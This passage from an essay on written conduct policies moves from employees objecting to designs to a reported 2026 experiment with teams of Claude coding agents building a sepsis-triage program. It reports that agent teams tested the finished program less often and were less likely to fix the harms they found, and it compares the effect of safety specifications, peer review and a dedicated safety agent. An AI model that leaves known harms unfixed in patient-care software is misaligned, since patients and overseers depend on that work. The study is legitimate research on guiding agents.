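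A symbolic policy can therefore gain force, but only if a law, a customer, a group of employees or a manager with authority backs it. Companies could find out how much the text itself contributes by recording each objection to a design, whether the employee cited a policy, and what happened next. Employees might cite the policy mainly when they already have a strong case, so companies would need to compare objections that are similarly serious and would cost about the same to act on.

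### Written rules for teams of AI agents

AI agents now write much of the code at leading AI companies, so written rules may have to influence them as well as people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one manager agent and eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, but could not meet both the safety target and the cost target. The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's did, partly because teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix the harms they found. When the manager wrote a safety specification and shared it with the coders, the programs caught about 15 percentage points more cases on average, though the benefit varied between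 models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Making one coding agent responsible for safety, with permission to change any file, increased the share of cases caught by 26 points, and combining this with the specification increased it by 32. The specification seems to have made agents more cautious about their own parts of the program, but it did not make them test the whole program more often. It was written for a single program with a measurable target, so the experiment is weak evidence that agents would follow a general code like the ACM's.
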